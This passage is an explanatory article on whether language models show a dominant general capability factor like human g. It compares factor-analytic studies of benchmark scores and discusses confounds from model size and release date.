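# Does the general capability factor in language models weaken or strengthen at the frontier?

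## What is a general factor, and how is it found in test scores?

A general factor is a statistical dimension that accounts for most of what a set of different tests have in common. Psychologists have known of one in people since 1904, and call it g. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show a similar pattern. Developers and outside testers score them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, and a model that scores higher than others on one benchmark usually does so on most. Since 2023 researchers have used methods from intelligence research to work out how many separate abilities lie behind these scores, and whether one dimension still dominates at the frontier, meaning among the strongest models available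 at a given time. They report their results as percentages, but similar percentages often measure different things.

### Spearman's schoolboys

The English psychologist Charles Spearman first tested children at a village school, but his most detailed evidence came from a boys' preparatory school. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he adjusted the boys' examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics for age. He then compared them with a ranking of the boys' musical talent and a laboratory test of the smallest difference in pitch each boy could hear. His main series included 22 boys.

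For each pair of measures he calculated a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. At 1, they rise and fall together perfectly. At 0, a boy's score on one measure doesn't help predict his score on the other. Below 0, high scores on one tend to go with low scores on the other.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
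| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen pairs of tests correlate positively, a pattern psychologists now call the positive manifold. Musical talent correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with an ear for pitch (0.40), which is odd if abilities are separate from one another.

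Spearman also noticed an order in the table. Classics has the highest correlations with nearly every other test, French comes next, and so on down to music. One hidden variable could produce this order if each test depends partly on a common factor and partly on something specific to that test. A test's loading is how strongly it depends on the common factor, and under this model the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. A single factor fitted to Spearman's table has loadings of 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music. The predicted correlation between classics and French is therefore 0.96 × 0.88 = 0.84, and the observed correlation is 0.83. All fifteen predictions are within about 0.06 of the observed values. But with only 22 boys, each correlation is uncertain by far more than that, so the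 close fit is weak evidence by itself. The positive manifold has lasted because a century of larger studies found it again.

Spearman also found an exception. When he compared two Latin papers with two French papers, papers in the same language correlated at 0.66 and 0.71, while papers in different languages correlated at only 0.59. He calculated that about a quarter of what each same-language pair had in common was specific to that language. A factor like this, shared by only some of the tests, is called a group factor.

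### From a table of scores to a percentage

Modern studies usually start with principal component analysis, a procedure that needs no theory of what the tests measure. It runs as follows.

1. Lay out the scores with one row per test taker and one column per test. The columns together are the battery.
2. Standardise each column: subtract its average and divide by its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average. Every test now has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, so a battery of K tests has a total variance of K.
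3. Compute the correlation of every pair of columns and put the results in a K-by-K grid, the correlation matrix, with 1s down the diagonal because each test correlates perfectly with itself.
4. Find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most across the test takers, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue of the matrix. Then find the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and continue until there are K of them. The K eigenvalues always add up to K.
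5. Divide the first eigenvalue by K. The result is the first-component share, the usual measure of how dominant a general factor is.

Spearman's six measures have a first eigenvalue of about 4.10, so the first component's share is 4.10 out of 6, or 68%. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed the scores of 19 language models on five benchmarks and obtained eigenvalues of 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. The first component's share there is 4.50 out of 5, or 90%.

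Standardising the scores in step 2 removes the level of performance. If every model in the table gained ten points on every benchmark, the correlations and the share would stay the same. A general factor describes how the test takers differ from one another, so a group of weak models can have just as strong a factor as a group of capable ones. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, point out that computer scientists mostly use "artificial general intelligence" to mean a human level of performance, whereas psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean a pattern of correlations that is found at every level.

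How large the first component's share of the variance must be to mean anything depends on the number of tests. Suppose K tests all correlate with one another at the same value r. By symmetry, the first component weights them equally. Multiplying the correlation matrix by a column of 1s gives 1 + (K − 1)r in each row, so this is the first eigenvalue. The other eigenvalues are each 1 − r. Three tests that correlate at 0.5 have a first eigenvalue of 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, which is 67% of the total of 3. Three uncorrelated tests have a first eigenvalue of 1, which is still 33%.

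| Number of tests | Share at r = 0 | Share at r = 0.5 | Share at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 87% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 84% |
| 12 | 8% | 54% | 82% |
| 30 | 3% | 52% | 81% |

Written another way, the share is r + (1 − r)/K. The second term raises the share when there are few tests, and it shrinks slowly as more are added. A fall from 60% to 54% could therefore come from weaker correlations between abilities or just from adding seven benchmarks. Real batteries do not have equal correlations, but the formula is close if r is the average correlation. Spearman's average of 0.61 gives an eigenvalue of 4.07, while the true value is 4.10.

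### Components and factors

Principal component analysis summarises all the variance in the battery, whatever its origin. Factor analysis is a model of where the variance comes from. In the notation of Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper (2021), in *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, the standardised score on test j is

Y_j = λ_j1 η_1 + λ_j2 η_2 + … + ε_j

where each η is a common factor, each λ is a loading, and ε is the part specific to the test, including measurement error. With uncorrelated factors, the squared loadings of a test add up to its communality, the part of its variance that it shares with the battery. The calculation differs in one place. Principal component analysis works on the full correlation matrix, with 1s on the diagonal. Factor analysis puts the communalities there instead, so that only shared variance enters.

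The same scores therefore yield three different percentages. One is the first-component share. Another is the general factor's share of total variance, which analysts calculate by summing the squared loadings on the factor and dividing by the number of tests. The third is the common-variance share, the factor's percentage of the variance the tests share.

| Battery | First-component share | Factor's share of total variance | Common-variance share |
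|---|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated tests | 33% | 0% | nothing to divide |
| Three tests at r = 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| Spearman's six measures | 68% | 63% | 100% |

The last column shows 100% because a single extracted factor accounts for all the common variance by construction, however weak the correlations are. The common-variance share is informative only when the analyst extracts several factors, and it then depends on how many the analyst chose. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports both kinds of figure for 96 configurations of recent language models on twelve benchmarks, where a configuration is one model at one setting of reasoning effort. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of total variance. In a three-factor extraction, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of common variance, although the usual rules supported only one factor. Both figures describe the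 same scores, but a reader who found the 79.4% in one paper and the 74.5% in a later one might conclude that the general factor had weakened by about five points.

The better method depends on the purpose. Zhu prefers factor analysis because a component mixes what the tests share with what is specific to each, and a general ability concerns only the shared part. The first-component share requires fewer decisions. Shares from different studies can be compared safely only if they are the same kind, and preferably if they come from a similar number of tests.

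### How many factors are there?

Every battery of K tests has K components, most of them noise, so an analyst needs a rule for how many to keep. The oldest common one is the Kaiser rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 because a factor should explain at least as much variance as a single test. But the eigenvalues average 1, so in any finite sample some will exceed 1 by chance even if the tests are unrelated, and the rule will keep factors that do not exist. *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches* reports a simulation with 200 test takers and four true factors in which the Kaiser rule, applied to principal components, kept too many factors.

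The rule of keeping only factors with eigenvalues above 1 can also miss real factors. In Krakauer's five-benchmark battery, the first eigenvalue of 4.50 leaves only 0.50 for the other four together, so no second factor could have reached 1, whatever the models' abilities were like.

Parallel analysis replaces the fixed threshold of 1 with thresholds computed from random numbers. The analyst generates, say, a hundred tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real one and computes the eigenvalues of each. The analyst then compares the first real eigenvalue with the first random ones, the second with the second, and so on, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the random average or, more strictly, the random 95th percentile. In Zhu's data, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, above the random 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below the random 1.57, so only one factor was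 kept. *Risky Business* surveys studies that compare the rules and reports that parallel analysis consistently does better than the Kaiser rule.

Ilić and Gignac cite an error rate of about 25% for the number of factors that parallel analysis recommends. Cosemans and colleagues also explain a flaw in its logic. Random data with no factors are the right comparison only for the first eigenvalue, and the second should be compared with data that already contain one factor. This flaw matters a great deal when the first factor is very large. Zhu's first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a total of 12, which left 2.47 for the other eleven components. A second factor would have needed nearly two thirds of that remainder to be counted. A one-factor result in such a battery is therefore good evidence that the first factor dominates, but rather poor evidence that there are no others.

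The size of the first factor is only a loose guide to the number of factors, as two analyses show. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models on ten benchmarks, the general factor accounts for 75% of total variance, and parallel analysis supports only that factor. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor accounts for almost 70%, but parallel analysis supports up to three components.

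Omega hierarchical is the fraction of the variance in test takers' total scores on a battery that comes from the general factor. A value near 1 means that the total score is a good measure of the general factor, though the individual tests may still measure other things. For example, twelve tests that correlate at 0.5 through a single factor have an omega of 0.92, even though half the variance in each test is specific to that test, because the specific parts largely cancel out in the sum. With only three such tests, omega is 0.75. The figure also depends on the analyst's model, since a group factor that the model omits can be counted as part of the general factor.

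### The human yardstick

According to the figures Ilić and Gignac collect, people's scores across a wide range of cognitive tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in test performance. They put the usual omega hierarchical in the middle to high 0.80s. Krakauer gives 40 to 60% as the first principal component's share of variance. The difference between the two ranges is roughly what the arithmetic predicts. If twelve tests correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, the first component's share is 50 to 54%, while a single factor behind them would account for 45 to 50%. With only five tests, the same correlations give a first-component share of 56 to 60%, which is a fairer comparison for a five-benchmark battery like Krakauer's.

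The general factor's share of the variance differs more widely among individual tests. Kyllonen's *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics* puts it at 30 to 70% of the variance between people in any one test score.

The rest of the variance has structure as well. In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave a broader set of tests to college students and found evidence for seven group factors, among them verbal comprehension, spatial visualisation and reasoning. For a time this looked like a refutation of Spearman. Later researchers showed that the findings fit together if a test score can depend on general, group and specific factors at once. The standard synthesis is that of John Carroll, who in 1993 reanalysed 460 data sets from nearly a century of research and proposed three levels, or strata:

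- At the top is the general factor.
- In the middle are eight broad abilities, such as fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems), crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge), visual perception and processing speed.
- At the bottom are the narrow abilities, between 4 and 14 under each broad one, and more than 70 in all by the count in *Giftedness*, a 2026 review.

Researchers disagree about how much the middle level matters. *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies* reanalysed a selection of his data sets with newer methods and concluded that he had probably extracted too many broad factors for most of them. Almost none of those factors gave clinicians much information beyond what general intelligence already provided. This result concerns how useful the separate scores are, so group factors could still be real but small.

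### A factor is not yet a cause

None of this establishes that people have a single thing in their heads that makes them good at tests. When every correlation in a battery is positive, a theorem about matrices guarantees that the first component has positive weights on every test, so finding such a component adds no evidence beyond the correlations themselves. The share of variance it explains has to be measured, but many different mechanisms can produce the same share.

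McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, distinguishes psychometric g, the factor that an analyst extracts from scores, from theoretical g, whatever mechanism in the brain produces that factor, which nobody has yet identified. Krakauer makes the same distinction for language models. Spearman wrote of "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" and left its nature to "a later and very different task". Carroll thought g might well reflect something biological but conceded that it could turn out to be a "mathematical artifact". John Horn, whose theory shares most of Carroll's broad abilities, rejected the general factor at the top of Carroll's model and regarded g as a statistical abstraction. Carroll and Horn could disagree about the same positive correlations because a set of correlated broad abilities can describe a table of scores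 with or without a general factor above them.

The candidate causes are different for language models, and some can be measured directly, such as the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Many uses of a general factor do not require knowing its cause. A strong psychometric factor is enough to justify predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, as long as the models and benchmarks resemble those in the original table. However, it does not justify expecting that improving one ability will improve the others.

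### When the test takers are language models

The calculation is the same for language models, but the rows of the score table stand for models instead of people, and the columns stand for benchmarks instead of tests.

A psychologist samples people from a population that exists independently of the tests, whereas language models come in families. One company trains a base model, and others adjust it slightly and publish the result under a new name. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Commercial leaderboards have the same problem when they list one model at several effort settings. Near-copies make a sample look larger than it is. They also make the threshold for keeping a factor in parallel analysis too low, because the random tables used for comparison have independent rows.

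The table of scores is also incomplete. People in a study normally take every test, but nobody runs a 2025 benchmark on every model from 2020. Krakauer's full table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks is only 42% full, so his main calculation uses just 19 models and five benchmarks. Zhu kept only the 96 of 548 configurations that had all twelve scores. Models with complete scores are not a random sample, because they are the ones someone thought worth testing on everything.

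Benchmark scores contain far less random error than human test scores, which by itself makes a general factor look stronger. Ilić and Gignac report a median reliability of 0.97 for their benchmark scores, where 1 means no random error. The manual of the WAIS-IV, a standard intelligence test for adults, gives 0.88 for its parts, and they think 0.75 to 0.80 is more realistic in practice. Random error lowers correlations, and Spearman's paper gives a formula to correct for this. If people's scores were as reliable as the models', the formula would raise an average human correlation of 0.475 to about 0.52, or to about 0.6 using the lower estimates of human reliability. The choice of tests also makes the general factor look stronger in models, because a narrower battery produces higher correlations and none of the twelve benchmarks in that study measured spatial ability, which a full human battery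 would include.

The largest difference between language models and human test-takers is that models have developers who are trying to improve them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, stresses that a model's size predicts its scores more strongly than anything predicts scores in human samples. Krakauer adds that early models are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything, which is enough to make every pair of benchmarks correlate. Spearman had a version of this problem, because older boys ranked higher in class. In his school, correcting for age raised the correlation between performance in lessons and pitch discrimination from 0.45 to 0.69, because hearing did not improve with age and the age differences had only obscured the connection. Newer language models tend to score higher on every benchmark, so correcting for release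 date should lower the correlations.

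## Do language models have a dominant general factor?

Nearly all studies that compare a wide range of models find one dimension much larger than any other. But researchers report from one to eight factors, and much of the disagreement comes from their choice of tasks and methods.

### The first estimates: 85% and 66%

Ilić (2023) made the first estimate in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, using all 1,232 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public table of scores for models anyone can download. The models ranged from 1 million to 180 billion parameters. Ilić started with 60 tests: ARC Challenge (school science questions), HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation of a passage), TruthfulQA (questions with popular but false answers) and the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Guessing scores about 25% on most of these tests, so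 Ilić dropped every test on which fewer than 80% of the models reached 26%. That left the first three tests and about twenty MMLU subjects.

The remaining tests had an average correlation of 0.84. One factor accounted for 85.4% of the variance, and a second added less than two percentage points. Three of the four rules for deciding how many factors to keep supported one factor, but the fourth, parallel analysis, supported two. Ilić rejected the second factor because it correlated at 0.8 with the first and was the main influence on only one test, TruthfulQA. In another data set, of 88 models on the ten tests of GLUE, an older collection of short language tasks, the average correlation was the same and one factor accounted for 85% of the variance.

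The tests within each battery were very similar, which makes these figures less impressive. To check that the factor did not depend on particular tests, Ilić drew two random sets of ten tests with no overlap, extracted a factor from each, and repeated this a hundred times. The two factors correlated at 0.99 on average. But 57 of the 60 tests were subjects of the same exam, so the two sets measured nearly the same thing and a high correlation was almost inevitable. TruthfulQA, which is unlike the others, had a loading of only 0.57, compared with an average of 0.92. Two of the ten GLUE tests are versions of a single test.

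Ilić and Gignac (2024) separately analyzed newer data, and later papers sometimes mix up the two sets of figures. After removing near-copies, they covered 591 models and 12 tests chosen to match broad abilities from human research. The average correlation was 0.73, the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and omega hierarchical was 0.94.

Weaker correlations explain only part of the drop from 85% to 66%. The 2023 preprint fitted a single factor, which accounts for all the variance the tests share. The 2024 paper fitted a bifactor model, in which a test can depend on both the general factor and a group factor. A single factor behind correlations of 0.73 would account for about 73% of the variance, so perhaps 12 points of the drop come from the lower correlations. The other seven or eight points are presumably variance that was assigned to the one group factor the analysis found,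 which combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing.

Ilić and Gignac also expected to find a separate factor for fluid reasoning but did not. They draw little from this result because two of their reasoning tests were largely mathematical and none used the visual puzzles psychologists prefer. They also leave open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or only acquired achievement.

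### Three factors, or eight

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large set of benchmarks from Stanford University. They found three factors and concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic". In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors.

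| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for the number of factors | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić, 2023 | 1,232 | about 23 | Four rules, three of which gave one factor | 1 |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 general, 1 group |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3, correlated |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalues above 1, and 85% of variance explained | 8, uncorrelated |

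Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method to choose the number of factors, stopping where another factor would not improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity. Their three factors accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. They interpreted these factors as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning.

The largest of these factors explains 33% of the variance, which is not comparable to Ilić's 85% because Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors. Rotation chooses new axes for the factors so that each test loads mainly on one of them. This changes how the variance is divided among the factors, but not the total they explain.

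Suppose a battery has two mathematics tests and two reading tests, with correlations of 0.8 within each subject and 0.5 between subjects. The first component has an eigenvalue of 2.8, or 70% of the variance, and all four tests load 0.84 on it. The second has an eigenvalue of 0.8, or 20%, and separates mathematics from reading. An analyst who keeps only eigenvalues above 1 will report one dominant factor that explains 70% of the variance. Another analyst, who keeps both components and rotates them, will report from the same scores a mathematics factor and a reading factor that explain 45% each, and no general factor.

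The scores reported by Burnell and colleagues also contain a large general dimension. The 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, which implies that the first component explains about 58% of the variance, somewhat above the 50 to 54% typical of people. The three factors also correlated with one another: comprehension at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and reasoning at 0.22 with language modelling. Under Spearman's rule, each of these correlations is the product of two loadings on a higher general factor, which gives comprehension a loading of almost exactly 1, reasoning 0.51 and language modelling 0.43. These values are very uncertain because they come from only 29 models, but finding three correlated factors is not evidence against a general factor.

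The choice of tasks matters as much as the rotation. The language-modelling factor that Burnell and colleagues found depends on four tasks, three of which measure how well a model predicts raw text. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be worse at this and better at reasoning. Most leaderboards of chatbot benchmarks include no text-prediction tasks, so an analysis of their scores cannot find this factor even if the models differ on it.

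The small sample is a more serious problem. The three-factor solution fit poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common index for which analysts usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that copes better with small samples, and it also gave three factors. But it used the same 29 models, a few of which had extreme scores. On the reasoning factor, two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT davinci scored 3.6 and 3.1, while the next highest score was 1.0. Those two models account for nearly four fifths of the variance in the reasoning scores. They probably also explain the 0.92 correlation between TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, even though the two subjects have little obvious connection. On the language-modelling factor, one small model with a score of −4.0 accounts for more than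 half of the variance. A different sample of models might have produced different factors.

Maimon and colleagues had twice as many models and tested all of them on 44 tasks, including summarising, dialogue, medical questions and law. They chose the number of factors by combining eigenvalues above 1 with a target of 85% of the variance, whereas parallel analysis has no variance target. Such a target tends to produce more factors when the tasks are more varied, because specialised tasks share less variance with the others and each needs its own factor to reach 85%.

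Maimon and colleagues also used a rotation that keeps the eight factors uncorrelated, which rules out a general factor above them. Anything all 44 tasks have in common is attributed to the separate skills instead. Ilić had avoided this kind of rotation for that reason. Some of the eight factors are also weak. The highest loading on the factor labelled social and ethical judgement is 0.38, so it explains about 14% of the variance in the task it relates to most strongly.

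The eight factors found by Maimon and colleagues are stable. When the researchers removed 30% of the models at random, every factor stayed within 14 degrees of its original direction, and removing any one task moved the solution by at most 2.4 degrees. The factors therefore do not depend on a few models, though those of Burnell and colleagues may. But they fit newer models less well. When the researchers fitted the factors to 48 older models and used them to reconstruct the scores of up to 12 newer ones, the error rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42. Stability also does not show whether eight separate skills describe the models better than one general factor with several small group factors, because both descriptions can fit the same eight-dimensional space.

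One check by Maimon and colleagues favours the simpler description. They compared 13 models' scores with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The average of the eight skills had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the ratings, compared with about 0.86 for a plain average of the task scores.

HellaSwag appears in three of these batteries. In Ilić's preprint it is an almost pure measure of the general factor, with a loading of 0.94. In Burnell and colleagues' study it loads 0.88 on comprehension and close to zero on reasoning. In Maimon and colleagues' study it loads 0.79 on everyday language understanding. The factor HellaSwag appears to measure depends on which other tests are in the battery and how many factors the analyst allows.

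### The evidence from 2026

One factor still dominates in newer studies, which use harder benchmarks and more capable models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the total variance across 156 models on ten benchmarks from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so each shares more than half of its variance with the factor. Ilić used the same method in 2023, so the 75% is the same kind of figure as Ilić's 85%, though the two studies' benchmarks have little in common.

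In the same paper, researchers gave up to ten recent models a picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic test of fluid reasoning in which the test taker completes a pattern. Scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' averages on standard benchmarks, but across six models they correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract visual puzzles. These results hint at a separate visual factor that a battery of text benchmarks would not detect, though they cover too few models to establish one.

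*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* has the broadest battery. Its data set, WILD, contains the answers of 65 models from 26 organisations to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Every model answered every question under the same testing software, so the data have none of the gaps that force other analysts to discard most of their models. Small batteries inflate the first component's share, but with this many tasks the effect on the first factor's share of almost 70% is negligible. The main limitation here is that WILD excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

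Parallel analysis allowed up to two more factors in WILD, and the researchers tested how much these improve predictions. They used a statistical model to predict a language model's scores on 112 tasks from a few of its answers to other questions. The language model was not in the statistical model's training data. One version of the statistical model described each language model by a single ability, and another by three, including a general one. When the researchers used the statistical model to choose a fixed set of informative questions, the single ability predicted about as well as three up to around 32 answers. With more answers, three abilities predicted better, so the additional factors are real.

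Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Benchmarks within a category share something extra, but most of what they have in common extends to other categories.

Looking beyond the usual examinations is a stronger test of generality. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 models on 67 text-based creativity data sets, grouped into six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and engineering, stories, figurative language and humour. The first component had an eigenvalue of 4.89 out of 6, which means it explained 81.5% of the variance. No other eigenvalue exceeded 0.47, and parallel analysis kept only the first component. All six domains had loadings between 0.87 and 0.94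 on it.

The 81.5% is not comparable with the other percentages, because Beaty and colleagues averaged the data sets within each domain before they looked for factors. Averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each data set and so raises the correlations. A share of 81.5% means that the six domain averages correlate at about 0.78. If all 67 data sets correlated equally with one another, a correlation of only 0.24 between single data sets would produce this. The same analysis on the 67 separate data sets would then give a first-component share of about 25%. The true correlations may well be higher, but the 81.5% does not rule out weak correlations between individual creativity tests.

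Beaty and colleagues also asked whether their factor was just reasoning ability. They measured fluid reasoning with letter puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet, so that models could not rely on memorised patterns. After they statistically removed scores on these puzzles from the six domains, one factor remained. Its internal consistency, a measure of how closely the six domains are related, fell only from 0.96 to 0.91, but this corresponds to a larger fall in the average correlation between domains, from about 0.78 to 0.63.

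The creativity factor is therefore more than performance on letter puzzles, but it could still be largely the ordinary general factor. A single test measures fluid reasoning imperfectly, and controlling for it does not remove differences in knowledge and model size. The creativity score had a rank correlation of 0.62 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, slightly higher than its 0.55 with the letter puzzles. Beaty and colleagues did find some evidence for something specific to creativity. Asking models to "be creative" raised their scores on a smaller set of tasks about four times as much as switching on extended reasoning did, although the two experiments used different models.

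Even with a factor this strong, individual models have uneven profiles. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked first of the 83 models in problem solving but was outside the top five in every other domain.

### Is the factor stronger than in people?

At face value, the general factor is much stronger in language models than in people. The average correlation between tests is 0.73 in one Ilić analysis and 0.84 in the other, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Ilić also compares the average loading on the factor, which is 0.92 in models and about 0.6 in human tests.

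Part of the gap comes from the larger measurement error in human tests, but correcting for it raises the human average to between 0.52 and 0.6, at most halfway to 0.73.

Narrow test batteries may explain much of the rest. The 12 tests in the 2024 analysis cover only knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics, all through text. People's scores also correlate far more strongly on narrow batteries. Ilić and Gignac cite work by Schipolowski and colleagues on 6,701 schoolchildren, in which reading and writing ability correlated at 0.91 with specialised knowledge after correction for measurement error. They also cite a correlation of 0.85 between crystallised intelligence and reading and writing ability. A human battery of only reading and knowledge tests, scored as reliably as a benchmark, might therefore show as strong a general factor as the models' battery does. The comparison is only partial,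 since the models' battery also included mathematics.

Beaty and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving 201 people and 80 models the same five creative tasks, including inventing new uses for objects and writing short stories. Creativity was significantly more general across tasks in the models than in the people. Because both groups did the same tasks, a narrow set of tasks cannot by itself explain the difference. But the study covered only five tasks and used automatic scores for novelty and diversity as a proxy for creativity.

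Using the same tests also doesn't make the samples equivalent. Psychologists usually compare people of similar age, but analysts of language models often group tiny models with huge ones. The largest model in the 2023 preprint had 180,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. A comparable human sample would combine toddlers with university students, and nearly every test would correlate strongly with every other because the students would do better on all of them.

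Suppose two tests correlate at 0.5 among models of similar size, so that half of the variance in each test is general and half is specific. Now add smaller and larger models until the standard deviation of general ability doubles, while the specific variance stays the same. The general variance quadruples from 0.5 to 2, and the correlation rises to 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The general factor has gone from moderate to very strong, even though the abilities relate to each other as before among models of similar size.

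Some evidence suggests that a mixed sample does not always have such a large effect. Ilić cites a meta-analysis of 62 primate species, which also differ greatly in overall ability, where one factor explained only 47% of the variance. But those data came from thousands of separate papers on animal behaviour and are probably far noisier than benchmark scores.

Parameter count explains only part of the general factor in models. Its correlation with the factor was 0.48 in the 2023 preprint, or 23% of the variance, and Ilić and Gignac put its contribution at about 25%. They found the steepest gains between 100 million and 10 billion parameters and smaller gains above that. However, parameter count is a crude measure of how much a developer has put into a model, because newer models perform better at the same size. In the creativity battery, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters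 ranked ninth of 83, ahead of many larger models. A sample that spans several years therefore mixes weak and strong models even when they are all the same size.

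## How much of the factor is newer and larger models being better at everything?

Newer and larger models tend to do better on every benchmark, which strengthens the general factor in a sample that mixes models of different ages and sizes. Kearns tried to remove this effect by adjusting scores for model size, and Zhu by adjusting them for release date. Size or date accounts for roughly half of the average correlation between benchmarks in each data set. The remaining correlation is still enough to produce a dominant factor.

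### How a shared trend produces correlations

Suppose four models come out in each of three years, and all twelve take a coding test and a history test. Each cell below gives a model's coding score followed by its history score.

| Year | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20, 20 | 20, 40 | 40, 20 | 40, 40 |
| 2025 | 40, 40 | 40, 60 | 60, 40 | 60, 60 |
| 2026 | 60, 60 | 60, 80 | 80, 60 | 80, 80 |

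Within any one year, the correlation between models' coding and history scores is exactly zero. Of the two models that scored 20 on coding in 2024, one scored 20 on history and the other 40, and the same is true of the two that scored 40 on coding. Across all twelve models the correlation is 0.73, only because scores on both benchmarks rise by 20 points a year. This happens to be the average correlation between benchmarks that Ilić and Gignac found across their 591 models. Twelve benchmarks that rose together in this way, with enough models to keep them all uncorrelated within each year, would have a first-component share of 75%.

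Researchers who study ageing have the same problem. Hofer, Flaherty and Hoffman (2006), in *Cross-sectional analysis of time-dependent data*, showed with algebra and a simulation that measures which change with age can correlate strongly in a mixed-age sample, even if people who age faster on one measure do not age faster on another. They propose studying people in narrow age bands. For language models, that would mean comparing models released at about the same time.

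Real benchmark scores follow release dates closely. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), another paper by Zhu, reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. Among the 19 models in Krakauer's main analysis, Llama 2 70B Chat, from July 2023, has the lowest score on the general factor. Two of the latest models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, have the highest scores.

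### Taking the trend out

The usual correction is regression. For each benchmark, the analyst fits a line that predicts a model's score from its release date and subtracts the predicted score from the actual score to get the residual. A residual of +10 means the model scored ten points higher than is typical for its date. The analyst then looks for factors in the residuals instead of the scores. In the example above, every residual is +10 or −10, and the residuals for coding and history are uncorrelated.

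A formula gives the size of the correction. If two benchmarks correlate at r, and release date accounts for the same share s of the variance in each, their residuals correlate at

(r − s) / (1 − s)

In the example, r and s are both 0.73, so no correlation remains after adjusting for date. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.8 and date accounts for 40% of the variance in each, the residuals correlate at 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. The trend produced half of the original correlation, but removing it lowers the correlation by only a sixth because the scores also vary less. Correlations can therefore fall only slightly after date adjustment even when the trend is large.

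Some of what regression removes is real progress. Later models have better training data and methods, and a 2026 model that beats a 2024 model on every benchmark is more capable in general. Developers could be improving one underlying ability, or separate work on coding, mathematics and science could be advancing at the same pace. The scores would look the same either way, and regression removes the trend in both cases. Unadjusted correlations are the right ones for predicting how a new model will compare with an old one, while adjusted correlations are better for comparing models of the same age.

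Regression can also remove too little. A straight line misses sudden jumps in performance, and any jump that affects all benchmarks stays in the residuals, where it looks like a general ability.

### Adjusting for size

Kearns used the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 4,395 downloadable models ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The scores came from 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which earlier language models had done worse than the average human rater. The subtasks include detecting sarcasm, tracking shuffled objects and naming the shape that a piece of drawing code produces. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. When Kearns extracted five factors, one accounted for 72% of the common variance. A curve based on parameter count explained 47% of the variance in models' scores on that factor.

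To remove the effect of size, Kearns fitted a scaling law to each subtask, which is a formula that predicts performance from the size of a model:

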